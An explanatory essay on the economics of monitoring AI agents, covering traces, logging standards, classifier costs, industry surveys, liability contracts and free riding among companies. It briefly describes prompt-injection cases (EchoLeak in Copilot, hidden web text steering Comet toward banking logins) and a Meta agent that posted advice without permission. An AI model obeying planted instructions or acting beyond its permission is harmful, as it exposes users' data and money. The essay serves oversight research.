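# Why Developers Underinvest in Agent Observability and Which Incentives Change That

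## What agent observability is and what it costs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that act on the world, such as a web browser, a company database, an email account or a payments system. Most current agents consist of a language model and scaffolding, which is ordinary program code that assembles the model's inputs, carries out its tool calls and feeds back the results. The model chooses the steps as it goes, so nobody can work out from the code alone what an agent did on a given occasion. Agent observability is the ability to find out from recorded data what the agent did, with what inputs, and why.

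The companies that build and run agents pay for these records, but part of the harm that a good record could prevent falls on others, such as customers or businesses whose systems the agent touches. Companies may therefore record less than they should. For the same reason, bug bounties, audits, insurance, liability rules and legal duties to keep logs might change their behavior. Judging any of these incentives requires knowing roughly what a record contains, which losses it can prevent and what it costs.

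Five parties are involved in an agent's work or affected by it. The model provider supplies the language model, the developer builds an agent around it, and the deployer puts that agent to work in a business or other organization. The user gives the agent a task. The affected outsider has no say in any of this but can lose money or data when the agent goes wrong. One company can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, builds and runs some agents on its own models.

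### One refund, entry by entry

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that a software firm built on another company's model. A customer writes that a $180 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop allows refunds within 30 days, but an employee must approve any above $100. A trace is the ordered record of what happens as the agent handles this request, and a full one would have at least six entries.

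| Entry | What it holds | A failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The shop's standing instructions and the customer's message | The instructions omit the 30-day limit |
| Retrieved data | The order record and notes on the customer's account | The lookup returned someone else's order, or a note contains planted commands |
| Model call | Model version, settings, written reasoning, proposed refund | The order record was right and the model misread the delivery date |
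| Tool call | The request to the payments system: order number, amount, account | The model proposed $180 and the scaffolding sent $1,800 |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and what their screen showed | Nobody approved, or the employee saw a summary without the amount |
| Result | The payments system's reply | The system timed out after paying, and a retry paid again |

A prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page or database field that the model treats as an instruction.

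Most of these failures look the same on the shop's bank statement, as money that should not have gone out, but they need different fixes from different parties. The deployer can reword a bad policy, the developer must fix a retry that pays twice, and the model provider must address a model that started misreading dates after an update. The entries also need a shared identifier and reliable times. Without them, an investigator may have records of a payment and an approval but be unable to tell whether they belong together.

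The "why" is the weakest part of the definition. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text may contain the false assumption behind a mistake. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) count these reasoning traces among the few items that help with every kind of cause they consider, but warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

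### How a record reduces losses

People use the word "monitoring" for several different activities. Logging records what the agent does without intervening in the run. Live monitoring examines those records while the agent is still working and can pause it. Alerting notifies a person who has the authority to act. Investigation traces back through the stored records after something has gone wrong.

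Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, sharply distinguishes logging from live monitoring. Cruz argues that observability tools capture traces for later analysis and don't influence the run, so stopping a failure midway takes a separate layer that watches and intervenes. If the shop had only a log, the second $180 payment would go out, and the shop could use the log to find the cause the next morning. A live check that compared total refunds on an order with the order's price would block the payment.

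Earlier detection is the easiest benefit to quantify. If the retry fault causes 40 duplicate refunds a day at $180 each, it costs $7,200 a day. Finding it on day 2 because somebody read the alert, instead of at the accounts review on day 30, saves about $200,000.

Correct diagnosis matters because the wrong fix leaves the fault in place. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI could not have reached that conclusion without a record of what it had changed.

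A record can also deter carelessness and dishonesty. An employee whose name goes on each approval has a reason to read the screen, and a customer who knows the shop keeps the conversation has a reason not to falsely claim that a coffee machine is broken. This effect works on people and companies, and only if they expect someone to look at the record. It is plausible, but it rests on general reasoning about behavior under scrutiny, not on measured losses from agents.

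The last benefit is that developers can learn lessons for the next system. Aviation investigators sort accident causes by level, from the pilot's error up to the airline's procedures, and look for patterns across many cases. Public databases of AI incidents cannot yet support that kind of work because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which leave out the logs, system details and tool information that would identify a cause. Much of the benefit of a shared lesson would go to companies other than the one that kept the record.

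### What an investigator needs and who holds it

Ezell and colleagues sort the necessary information into three groups. Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), user prompts, outside material such as web pages, reasoning traces, actions and timestamps. System documentation and access covers how the provider trained the model, what changed between versions and the settings in force at the time. For serious cases, it also includes access to the system itself so that investigators can rerun the incident. Tool information covers which tools the agent had, what it tried to do with them, their state before and after, and any errors.

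The paper mostly addresses developers and deployers together. Dividing its list by who runs each component gives roughly the following.

| Party | What it usually holds |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data and methods, change logs for each model version, the means to rerun that version, and model inputs and outputs for as long as it keeps them |
| Developer | Scaffolding code and its change log, system prompts, logs from filters and other components |
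| Deployer | Business rules, user prompts, retrieved documents, tool permissions, approvals, the state of its own systems |
| User | The accounts and permissions they gave the agent, browser settings, software on their own machine |
| Affected outsider | Evidence of the harm, and usually nothing about the run |

So the shop cannot fully investigate its own refund. If the fault lies in a model update, the deciding evidence sits two companies away.

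EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows that public accounts of an incident can lack the information needed to explain it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would then leak confidential data without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to tell the hidden commands from a genuine request or had identified them and complied anyway. Outsiders would need the logged email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log for the patch to answer that question and to judge whether the patch was adequate.

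Model providers also keep evidence for only a limited time. According to the same paper, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a customer disputes a refund after six weeks, the model provider's part of the trace may be gone. The paper recommends longer storage where agents do riskier work, such as making financial decisions or purchases from a user's account.

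### Engineering and shared formats

Somebody has to write the code that produces the trace. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for data about running software. Its post *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the steps that take substantial engineering time for every new agent framework: find where recording can attach to the code, map the framework's operations to standard names, test the output, and maintain it all as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the resulting code. If that succeeds, each framework should take less engineering time.

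A common format also lowers the cost, since one set of tools can read traces from many agents. In OpenTelemetry's format, a trace is a tree of "spans", each covering one timed operation. The top span covers the whole agent run, and the spans below it cover individual model calls and tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has standard names for invoking an agent, retrieving data and executing a tool, which cover most steps of the refund. It has no name for a human approval, so a developer would have to add one.

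The format is widely used but unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists three coding assistants that already export data through it: VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform in public beta in October 2026. But the conventions, which moved to their own repository in June, still had the status "Development" in August. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release in that repository as of August 21.

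Changes in the format create maintenance work. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports changes to the generative AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier. In *Day 29｜展望*, a developer writing as Fngi (2026) warns that a dashboard that filters on an old field name can drop part of the data without raising an error. This is a bad way for a safety alert to fail, because people can't distinguish a missing alert from a period with no incidents.

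### Storage and privacy

Full traces are large partly because the scaffolding typically sends the model the whole history so far at each step. In a run of 20 model calls where each step adds 2,500 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters long in English), the final history is 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes. A log that stores the complete input to every call holds 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 525,000 tokens, or about 2.1 megabytes. Storing only what is new at each step avoids most of this but takes more engineering.

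Privacy risks are harder to eliminate through engineering, because the entries that explain a failure often contain personal data. The refund trace, for example, would include the customer's message, address and payment details. Storing such traces creates a target for thieves and a risk of leaks. Confidentiality agreements and privacy rules can also forbid keeping some of the material.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access controls as reasons not to record instructions, inputs and outputs by default. Developers can turn this recording on. For live systems with sensitive data or high volume, the specification recommends storing the content separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the trace.

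With content capture off, as it is by default, the refund trace would contain the model's name, the number of tokens, the duration and a record that the agent called the refund tool, but not the customer's message, the order record or the amount. That is enough to manage speed and cost, but it would help very little in finding out why the agent refunded $1,800. A company can therefore have traces for every run and still have little safety instrumentation, which is recording and alerting intended to prevent, stop or explain harm.

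### Automated checks and human review

Logged entries have to be examined, and when there are many, software does the first pass. The clearest published cost figures come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen exchanges with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the first generation raised computing costs by 23.7% and that the new generation adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

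*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains where the saving came from. The researchers first replaced the first-generation system's separate input and output filters with one classifier that reads both sides of the exchange. This caught more attacks but raised the cost to 150, taking the original system's cost as 100. They then added a smaller model, costing about a third as much, that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier costs *c* per exchange, this arrangement costs *c*/3 + 0.1*c*, and the small model accounts for 77% of the total, the share the paper reports. The cost fell to 27.8, partly because a newer large classifier and a more efficient pipeline cut costs threefold by themselves.

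The final step replaced the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula that runs on numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which brought the overhead down to 3.5% of its original level. Since the original overhead was 23.7%, the new one is about 0.8%, in line with Anthropic's rounded figure. Testers also found serious holes at a lower rate than in the first generation, so the saving did not come from weaker protection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that a probe backed by a more compute-intensive classifier keeps most of the classifier's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

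These figures are only a guide to the cost of monitoring agents, because the classifiers screen model outputs, along with their prompts, for a few dangerous subjects. A wrongful refund contains no dangerous text, and judging it requires the order record, the policy and the earlier steps of the run. A shop that rents its model over the internet also can't use a probe, because it can't see the model's internal computations. It can still copy the tiered design, using simple rules on amounts and accounts first and a language model second.

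Human review is the most expensive tier, and its cost depends almost entirely on how many runs the software flags. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged run. If the software flags 0.05% of runs, the rate at which Anthropic's finished system refused requests, one employee can review the 50 cases in about eight hours. If it flags 5.5%, the rate at which the probe alone passed requests on, the 5,500 cases require about 115 employees. A deployer that cannot hire that many has to raise the threshold for a flag and will miss more bad runs.

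## How much monitoring deployed agents have

Most companies that run agents in production keep some record of what the agents do. Far fewer can easily reconstruct a failure from that record, and many first learn of failures from customers. These are the most defensible conclusions from the surveys and product reviews of 2025 and 2026, most of which rely on public documents or come from companies with something to sell. None of them measured whether more monitoring would have prevented more loss than it cost, so they can't show whether companies monitor too little in the economic sense.

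### What 30 prominent agents show their users

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It is based on documentation, websites, demos and published papers as of December 31, 2025, with no original testing. Ten of the agents give users detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six show summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces. For usage monitoring, which the index records separately, 12 agents offer nothing or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. The counts overlap because an agent can display every step and still provide no usage statistics.

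A summary without tool traces would be little help with the coffee-machine refund, because "Checked the order and issued a refund" describes both the correct $180 payment and the mistaken $1,800 one.

These items cover what users can see, which may be much less than what the company stores. For Claude Code, the entry on usage monitoring mentions only that the user can see how much context (the text the model is working from) the session has used. It omits Claude Code's OpenTelemetry export and the inputs and outputs that Anthropic stored by default.

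The uncertainty is greatest for the 13 enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build their own agents. For many of these, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. Monitoring matters here because an incoming email or a database change can start such an agent with nobody watching. The product may still give paying customers a run history that the public documentation does not mention.

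Of the Index's 240 safety entries (eight items for each of 30 agents), 135 (56%) contain no public information, compared with 227 of 1,350 entries (17%) across the whole Index. These gaps are weak evidence about monitoring, because none of the eight items concerns logs or alerts. The items are guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), risk evaluations, safety results, third-party testing, benchmarks, known incidents and bug bounties, which 18 of the 30 agents have in some form. A blank under "known incidents" may also mean that there were none to report.

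Staufer and colleagues use "none found" for missing information and "none" for confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company with good internal monitoring had some reason to say so, so silence is weak evidence that a company lacks it. The evidence is weak because legal caution or lack of interest would also lead a company to stay silent.

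### Surveys and the companies that publish them

Five industry surveys come closer to covering what companies do internally: LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by Gravitee (2026), one by Monte Carlo, Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) and Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). All five publishers sell monitoring, related software or advice.

| Publisher | Who answered | Result | What the publisher sells |
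|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Organizations with agents, some already in production | 89% have some observability, 62% can inspect individual steps | Tracing tools |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives and managers at US and UK firms with at least 250 employees | About half of agents lack active monitoring and security | Software for managing agents |
| Monte Carlo | AI engineering leaders and practitioners | 72.7% name monitoring with alerts as a top requirement before launch | Agent monitoring |
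| Cleanlab | 95 leaders with live agents | Fewer than a third are satisfied with their observability and guardrail tools | AI reliability tools |
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries | About 80% lack mature governance of agents | Consulting |

In its marketing, a vendor can cite high adoption to argue that the remaining companies should catch up, or low adoption to argue that there is an urgent problem its product can fix.

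LangChain's 89% and Gravitee's "about half" can both be true, because LangChain counted organizations and Gravitee asked about the share of agents. A company that monitors its three main agents but not its three small ones would have "some observability" in LangChain's survey and 50% coverage in Gravitee's. Among respondents with agents in production, LangChain found that 94% had some observability and 71.5% had full tracing. So more than a fifth had some observability, such as a count of errors or tokens, but not the full tracing that the refund investigation would require. LangChain sells tracing tools, so the people who answer its survey probably trace more than average.

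Sources disagree on whether Gravitee's survey found 47% of agents monitored or 47% unmonitored. The company's original press release says 47% are "not actively monitored", and Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) similarly reports 42% to 50% unmonitored in each of five industries. However, CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), an article on the same survey, puts the average share not monitored and secured at 53%, which would leave 47% monitored. According to the article, Gravitee estimated a total of 3.1 million agents by multiplying an average of 36.9 per firm by about 85,250 firms. Of that total, 47% is 1.48 million, which rounds to the 1.5 million in the article's title, while 53% is 1.67 million.

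The arithmetic fits the press release better, but someone could still have reversed the label before calculating the headline number, and the same mistake would have carried over to the industry figures. Either way, the figure is roughly half, and the six-point difference matters less than what the question measured. An agent had to be both monitored and secured to count, so one with complete logs but weak passwords might not count. The executives were also estimating, and averaging percentages across firms gives a firm with five agents the same weight as one with 500.

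Monte Carlo's headline that 73% of enterprises "won't ship an AI agent without monitoring and alerting" was based on respondents naming monitoring as a top requirement, which is a stated preference. Their conduct looks different in *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026), a survey of 260 engineers, architects and executives at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. In total, 64% said their organization had deployed agents faster than its teams felt prepared to support. Only 47% of the engineers and architects said they could easily trace a failure from end to end.

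Deloitte's 80% figure is too broad to use as a monitoring rate. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include live monitoring and audit trails, but also clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone. A company with excellent traces but no written limits could reasonably answer that its governance was immature. The sample also covers leaders involved in any kind of AI, so some of the 80% may have had few agents to govern.

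Incident surveys don't show how much monitoring deployed agents have. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organizations had agents they had not known about and 65% had had an agent-related incident in the past year. Token Security, which sells agent security, financed that survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, found that 47% had had a security incident involving an agent. Gravitee's figure was 88%, but it included suspected incidents. Differences in wording and sampling could explain much of that range. Companies that monitor their agents more closely also find more incidents to report.

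### An independent study of agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence from researchers who don't sell monitoring. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. Most of the researchers work at universities, but some are at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and technology companies supported the project with gifts. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks and advise against treating the paper's percentages as fixed estimates for all agents.

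The study's main results don't include the share of agents with monitoring, but they describe what else keeps agents in check. Of the deployed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 52% mainly serve the company's own employees. Among the practitioners who answered a question on evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs. Several teams also limited what their agents could do. For instance, one agent that investigates system failures writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system.

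The best argument against treating every missing log as a failure is that restricted agents need less monitoring. An agent that can only draft a bug report needs fewer alerts than one that can pay out money, because an engineer will read the report before anything happens. Restricting agents may also make them safer for less money than monitoring would. The argument weakens as companies let agents take more steps alone. Even in 2025 it did not cover every risk, since 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data, which even a read-only agent can show to the wrong person.

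### Monitoring that pays for itself and monitoring that protects others

Some instrumentation gives most of its benefit to the company paying for it. A deployer pays for every token, loses customers when its agent is slow and pays engineers to find bugs, so token counts, response times and error traces can earn back their cost quickly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, is largely about this kind of monitoring, covering speed, spending, failure rates and debugging.

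Protective instrumentation mainly benefits people outside the company. Suppose the shop's agent confuses two customers with the same name and sends one of them the other's address and order history. Every number on the shop's dashboard looks good, because the run finishes in four seconds, costs two cents and produces no error, and the customer who received the message rates the service five stars. The shop would need a check that compares the recipient with the owner of the data to stop the message, and it would need the message's text to explain what happened when the victim complains six months later. OpenTelemetry omits that text by default, and an engineering team rarely needs it for that long.

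Storage rules can widen the gap. If the shop keeps every trace that ends in an error and a random 10% of the rest, it saves money and loses little that its engineers need. But the software records the misdirected message as a success, so its trace has a 90% chance of being discarded.

The same trace can serve both purposes, and work on reliability also protects customers. Fixing the retry fault, for example, spares the shop a loss and the customer a confusing second payment. The conflict arises once the agent works well enough for the company's own purposes, when the company decides what additional content to keep, how long to keep it, and which additional events should trigger an alert.

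There are signs that developers rank preventing harm below performance. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, 17% compliance and 3% governance. Interviewed teams said that they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security. Sekuj reports that 52% of engineers and architects learn of problems through customer complaints. Complaints only work if the injured person notices the harm and knows whom to blame, and a stranger whose data leaked often doesn't know about the leak or who caused it.

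Regulation may lead companies to add more oversight. Cleanlab found that 42% of regulated enterprises planned to add oversight features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated ones. But the whole sample was only 95 people, and banks and hospitals might want more oversight even without regulation because their mistakes have worse consequences.

### What would show underinvestment

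A company underinvests, in the economic sense, when it leaves out a measure that would prevent more loss than it costs. If *E*₀ is the expected yearly loss without the measure, *E*₁ the expected loss with it and *C* its yearly cost, the condition is

*E*₀ − *E*₁ > *C*.

The losses must include everyone's, not only the company's. The cost must include engineering, computing, storage, reviewers' time and any new privacy risk from the stored data.

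Suppose the shop's agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person 200 times a year, and each leak does $400 of harm on average, for an expected loss of $80,000. A check on outgoing messages that costs $25,000 a year and stops 90% of the leaks would prevent $72,000 of harm, so the shop should install it. At a smaller shop with 20 leaks a year, the same check would prevent only $7,200 of harm and would not be worth buying. If neither shop had the check, a survey would record them identically.

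The test applies to each added measure separately. With its first check in place, the larger shop still has 20 leaks a year, which cause $8,000 of harm. A second check that stopped half of those would prevent $4,000 of harm, so the shop would be right to refuse it at a price of $10,000, even though monitoring as a whole pays off many times over.

The shop can fail the test even if its incentives are sound. If it skips a cheap check that would have saved its own money, it has made a mistake, and the loss gives it a reason to learn. With the leaks, however, customers bear most of the $80,000 loss, so the shop could knowingly skip the check and still come out ahead.

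Showing underinvestment across real deployments would require data on losses for comparable agents with and without a specific measure, and on the measure's cost. The surveys contain neither. The closest evidence is Sekuj's finding that 63% of builders who had deployed too early had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they hadn't known about. That points to missing controls, but without dollar figures for the harm and the fix, it isn't possible to tell which controls were worth their cost.

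A large deployer could produce the missing data on how much a check reduces losses by turning it on for a random half of its agents and comparing losses after a few months. Complaints would miss harm that nobody noticed, and the check's own alerts would cover only one half, so reviewers would have to examine a random sample of runs from both halves by hand, using full traces kept for the purpose.

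## Why losses borne by others lead to too little monitoring

A company can profit from skipping a check when others would bear most of the resulting loss. It has a financial reason to consider harm to customers and strangers only if they can make it pay or if the harm loses it business. A model from the economics of computer security shows how quickly spending falls as the company's share of the loss shrinks.

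### A model of security spending

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modeled how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. *L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one, and *v* is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm adds no protection. Their product, *vL*, is the firm's expected loss. The same calculation applies to an agent's own mistakes if *L* is the cost of the damage multiplied by the probability of a situation in which the agent could cause it, and *v* is the probability that it does.

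Spending *z* dollars on protection lowers the chance of a breach, with diminishing returns. In the simplest version of the model, the expected loss after spending is

*vL* / (1 + *az*),

where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. If *a* is 0.00002 per dollar, the first $50,000 halves the loss. Halving it again takes another $100,000, and no amount of money brings it to zero.

The 2002 model counts only what the firm itself loses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language account of the model, describes an extension that adds the costs to other organizations and individuals. The loss share *s* is the firm's own part divided by the total. A firm that looks after its own interests picks the *z* that minimizes its part of the loss plus its spending:

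*s* · *vL* / (1 + *az*) + *z*.

One more dollar of protection reduces the firm's own expected loss by *a* · *s* · *vL* / (1 + *az*)². The firm keeps spending until that saving drops to exactly one dollar, which happens at

*z* = (√(*a* · *s* · *vL*) − 1) / *a*.

If the formula gives a negative number, the first dollar would save the firm less than a dollar, so it spends nothing.

Suppose an agent has an expected loss of $200,000 a year and *a* = 0.00002. These numbers are made up for illustration.

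| Loss share | The company spends | Expected loss that remains | Spending plus loss, for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 0.5 | about $20,700 | about $141,400 | about $162,100 |
| 0.25 | nothing | $200,000 | $200,000 |

A company stops spending on protection once its share of the loss falls to 25%. The first dollar of protection prevents $4 of expected loss, but the company would have borne only $1 of that, so it gains nothing by spending the dollar.

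If this company spent the efficient $50,000 anyway, it would save $25,000 of its own losses and end up $25,000 worse off, while everyone else would gain $75,000. In principle, the others could pay the company to install the monitoring and all would benefit, but the people whose addresses an agent will leak next year can't make that offer because they don't know they will be affected.

By the same algebra, if the company bears a share *s* of any loss and spends anything on monitoring, the remaining loss is 1/√*s* times what it would be if the company bore all losses. If the company bears half, the remaining loss is about 1.4 times as large.

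In this example, even a company that bears the entire loss prevents only half of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb show that with this formula the best amount to spend never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, which is exactly what the company in the example spends. For two broad families of formulas, the maximum is about 37%. An incident therefore doesn't prove that a company spent too little, since preventing some harm costs more than the harm itself.

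### What the model assumes

The model covers one period and one threat, and the firm can't change how often the threat arises. The firm is also risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000. Risk neutrality is a fair approximation for wrongful refunds but a bad one for losses large enough to bankrupt a company. Gordon and Loeb exclude losses that large.

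They also assume that spending can rise smoothly from zero with no fixed cost. They defend this by treating *z* as an addition to the security a firm already has. That reading also fits agent observability, because most companies already keep some traces.

Fixed costs would make a low loss share more damaging. Suppose the shop must first pay engineers $15,000 to connect its agent to an alerting system. If it bears the whole loss, protection still saves it $35,000 after that payment. If it bears half, it would have about $70,700 in losses, spend $20,700 on protection and pay the $15,000, for a total of $106,400. Doing nothing would cost it only $100,000, so the shop spends nothing on protection, although it would have spent $20,700 without the fixed cost.

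The result also depends on the size of the expected loss and the price of protection. If the expected loss is $2 million instead of $200,000, a company that bears 25% of the loss spends about $108,000, though the efficient amount is about $266,000. If each dollar buys twice as much protection in the original example, the same company spends about $10,400 instead of nothing. Cheaper monitoring, such as the tiered classifiers Anthropic developed, can therefore reduce harm even if the company's share of the loss stays the same.

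Gordon and Loeb also examine a formula under which very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on protecting it. An agent that obeys almost any planted instruction may be a similar case. If so, removing its access to the payments system would make more sense than monitoring it more closely, whatever share of the losses the company bears.

### Contracts that cap the vendor's loss

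Contracts between model providers and their business customers partly determine who bears a loss. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" and exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, business and data. Anthropic promises to defend customers against third-party intellectual property claims, and the cap doesn't apply to that promise. It makes no similar promise for claims that an agent paid the wrong person or leaked an address.

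OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 similarly caps liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. The agreement excludes all liability for services still in beta.

Suppose the software firm that built the shop's agent pays a model provider $3,000 a month, and a faulty model update causes $500,000 of direct losses that the firm must cover. The cap limits what the firm can recover from the provider to $36,000, a year's fees, which is about 7% of the loss. If the update had caused only $20,000 of direct losses, the cap would not matter. The cap therefore weakens the provider's incentive to prevent losses most when the losses are large, because under that contract the provider pays nothing for damages beyond $36,000.

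The terms also assign responsibility for monitoring. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purposes, "including where human review is appropriate". The agent provisions in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Users must also monitor their own accounts for mistaken purchases.

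A good argument for this arrangement is that the deployer knows whether an agent will summarize meeting notes or pay refunds, and can require approval for refunds above $100. The provider sees neither the refund policy nor the order records. It also sells the same model to thousands of businesses and would have to charge all of them more if it insured the riskiest. A cap moves losses from the provider to the deployer. This leads to too little monitoring when the provider could have caught the fault at a lower cost than the deployer, such as when a model update causes the same mistake at every customer.

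These contracts also bind only the parties that agreed to them. The woman whose address the shop's agent sent to a stranger never accepted the provider's terms, so liability law determines whether she can claim compensation from anyone.

### Harm to outsiders and harm that nobody traces

In their 2006 review *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore observe that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them doesn't suffer from the failure. One of their examples is antivirus software around 2000. Many viruses didn't damage the infected computer but used it to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. A computer owner might well have paid $20 for software to protect their own hard disk, but had little reason to pay it to protect Microsoft.

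Outsiders can push part of the loss back onto the company, but only if they notice the harm, find out who caused it and succeed in a claim. If the company bears a fraction *d* of the harm directly, an injured person traces the rest with probability *p*, and a person who traces it recovers a fraction *r*, then

*s* = *d* + (1 − *d*) · *p* · *r*.

Suppose the shop loses staff time worth 10% of the harm from a leak, victims trace 30% of leaks, and those who do recover half of their loss. The shop's share of the harm is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.235. With the illustrative numbers above, the shop spends nothing on monitoring because its share is just below the threshold of a quarter. If victims traced 60% of leaks, the share would be 0.37 and the shop would spend about $10,800. Victims also can't recover their full losses when the company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to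 pay.

Bank fraud gives some evidence that the share of losses a company bears affects how its staff behave as well as how much it spends. Anderson and Moore recount that US banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks suffered more fraud, as the theory predicts, but they also spent more on security, which the model above does not predict. Anderson and Moore's explanation is that bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Two countries' banks differ in many ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It does give a reason not to judge a company's monitoring by its budget, since an expensive alerting system prevents little if the staff have no reason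 to act on the alerts.

### Who bore the loss at Meta

In March 2026, sensitive company and user data at Meta became visible to employees who were not authorized to see it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyze it. The agent posted an answer without permission. The advice was wrong, and acting on it exposed the data for more than two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale.

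Meta paid for the response and the security review that followed. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports the company's statement that the data did not leak outside. If so, the exposure probably did users far less damage than a public leak would have. The remaining privacy risk still fell on users. An ordinary user has no practical way to learn whether an employee looked at their files, so they can hardly trace a loss, let alone recover it.

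The incident also shows how monitoring only the agent could miss the harm. The OECD incident database entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), describes an agent that acted without approval. In ITPro's account, however, the agent's only unapproved action was posting a message, and a person then made the change that exposed the data. A trace of the agent's tool calls would contain the forum post, but the change would appear in another system's log under an employee's name, and an investigator would have to connect the two.

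Meta employed everyone involved and could examine both systems, but customers who use another company's agent are in a weaker position. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which hidden text on a web page directed Perplexity's web-browsing agent, Comet, to a user's banking site to extract login details. The user or the bank would be the first to bear the loss from such a theft, while the company best placed to watch the agent's steps would lose nothing directly.

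### Free riding among the companies that hold the trace

Splitting the loss among several companies lowers spending on monitoring even if no outsider suffers. The model provider, developer and deployer each hold part of the trace, and each benefits from monitoring that another has paid for. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models this problem by letting each party choose its own effort when a system's reliability depends on everyone's. The outcome depends on how the efforts combine.

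In what Varian calls the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort. Only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost then makes any effort. Catching a runaway refund is close to this case, because any of the three companies could add a check that stops it.

Suppose that the deployer bears 40% of the $200,000 expected loss, the developer 30%, the provider 10% and outsiders 20%, and that a dollar of monitoring works equally well whoever spends it. The deployer would spend about $13,200. Alone, the developer would spend about $4,800, but the deployer's monitoring already protects it more than that would, so it spends nothing. The provider's share is too small to justify any spending, even if it were alone. If the three companies decided together, they would spend about $39,400, or $50,000 if they also counted outsiders' losses. Most of the shortfall in this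 example therefore comes from free riding among the companies.

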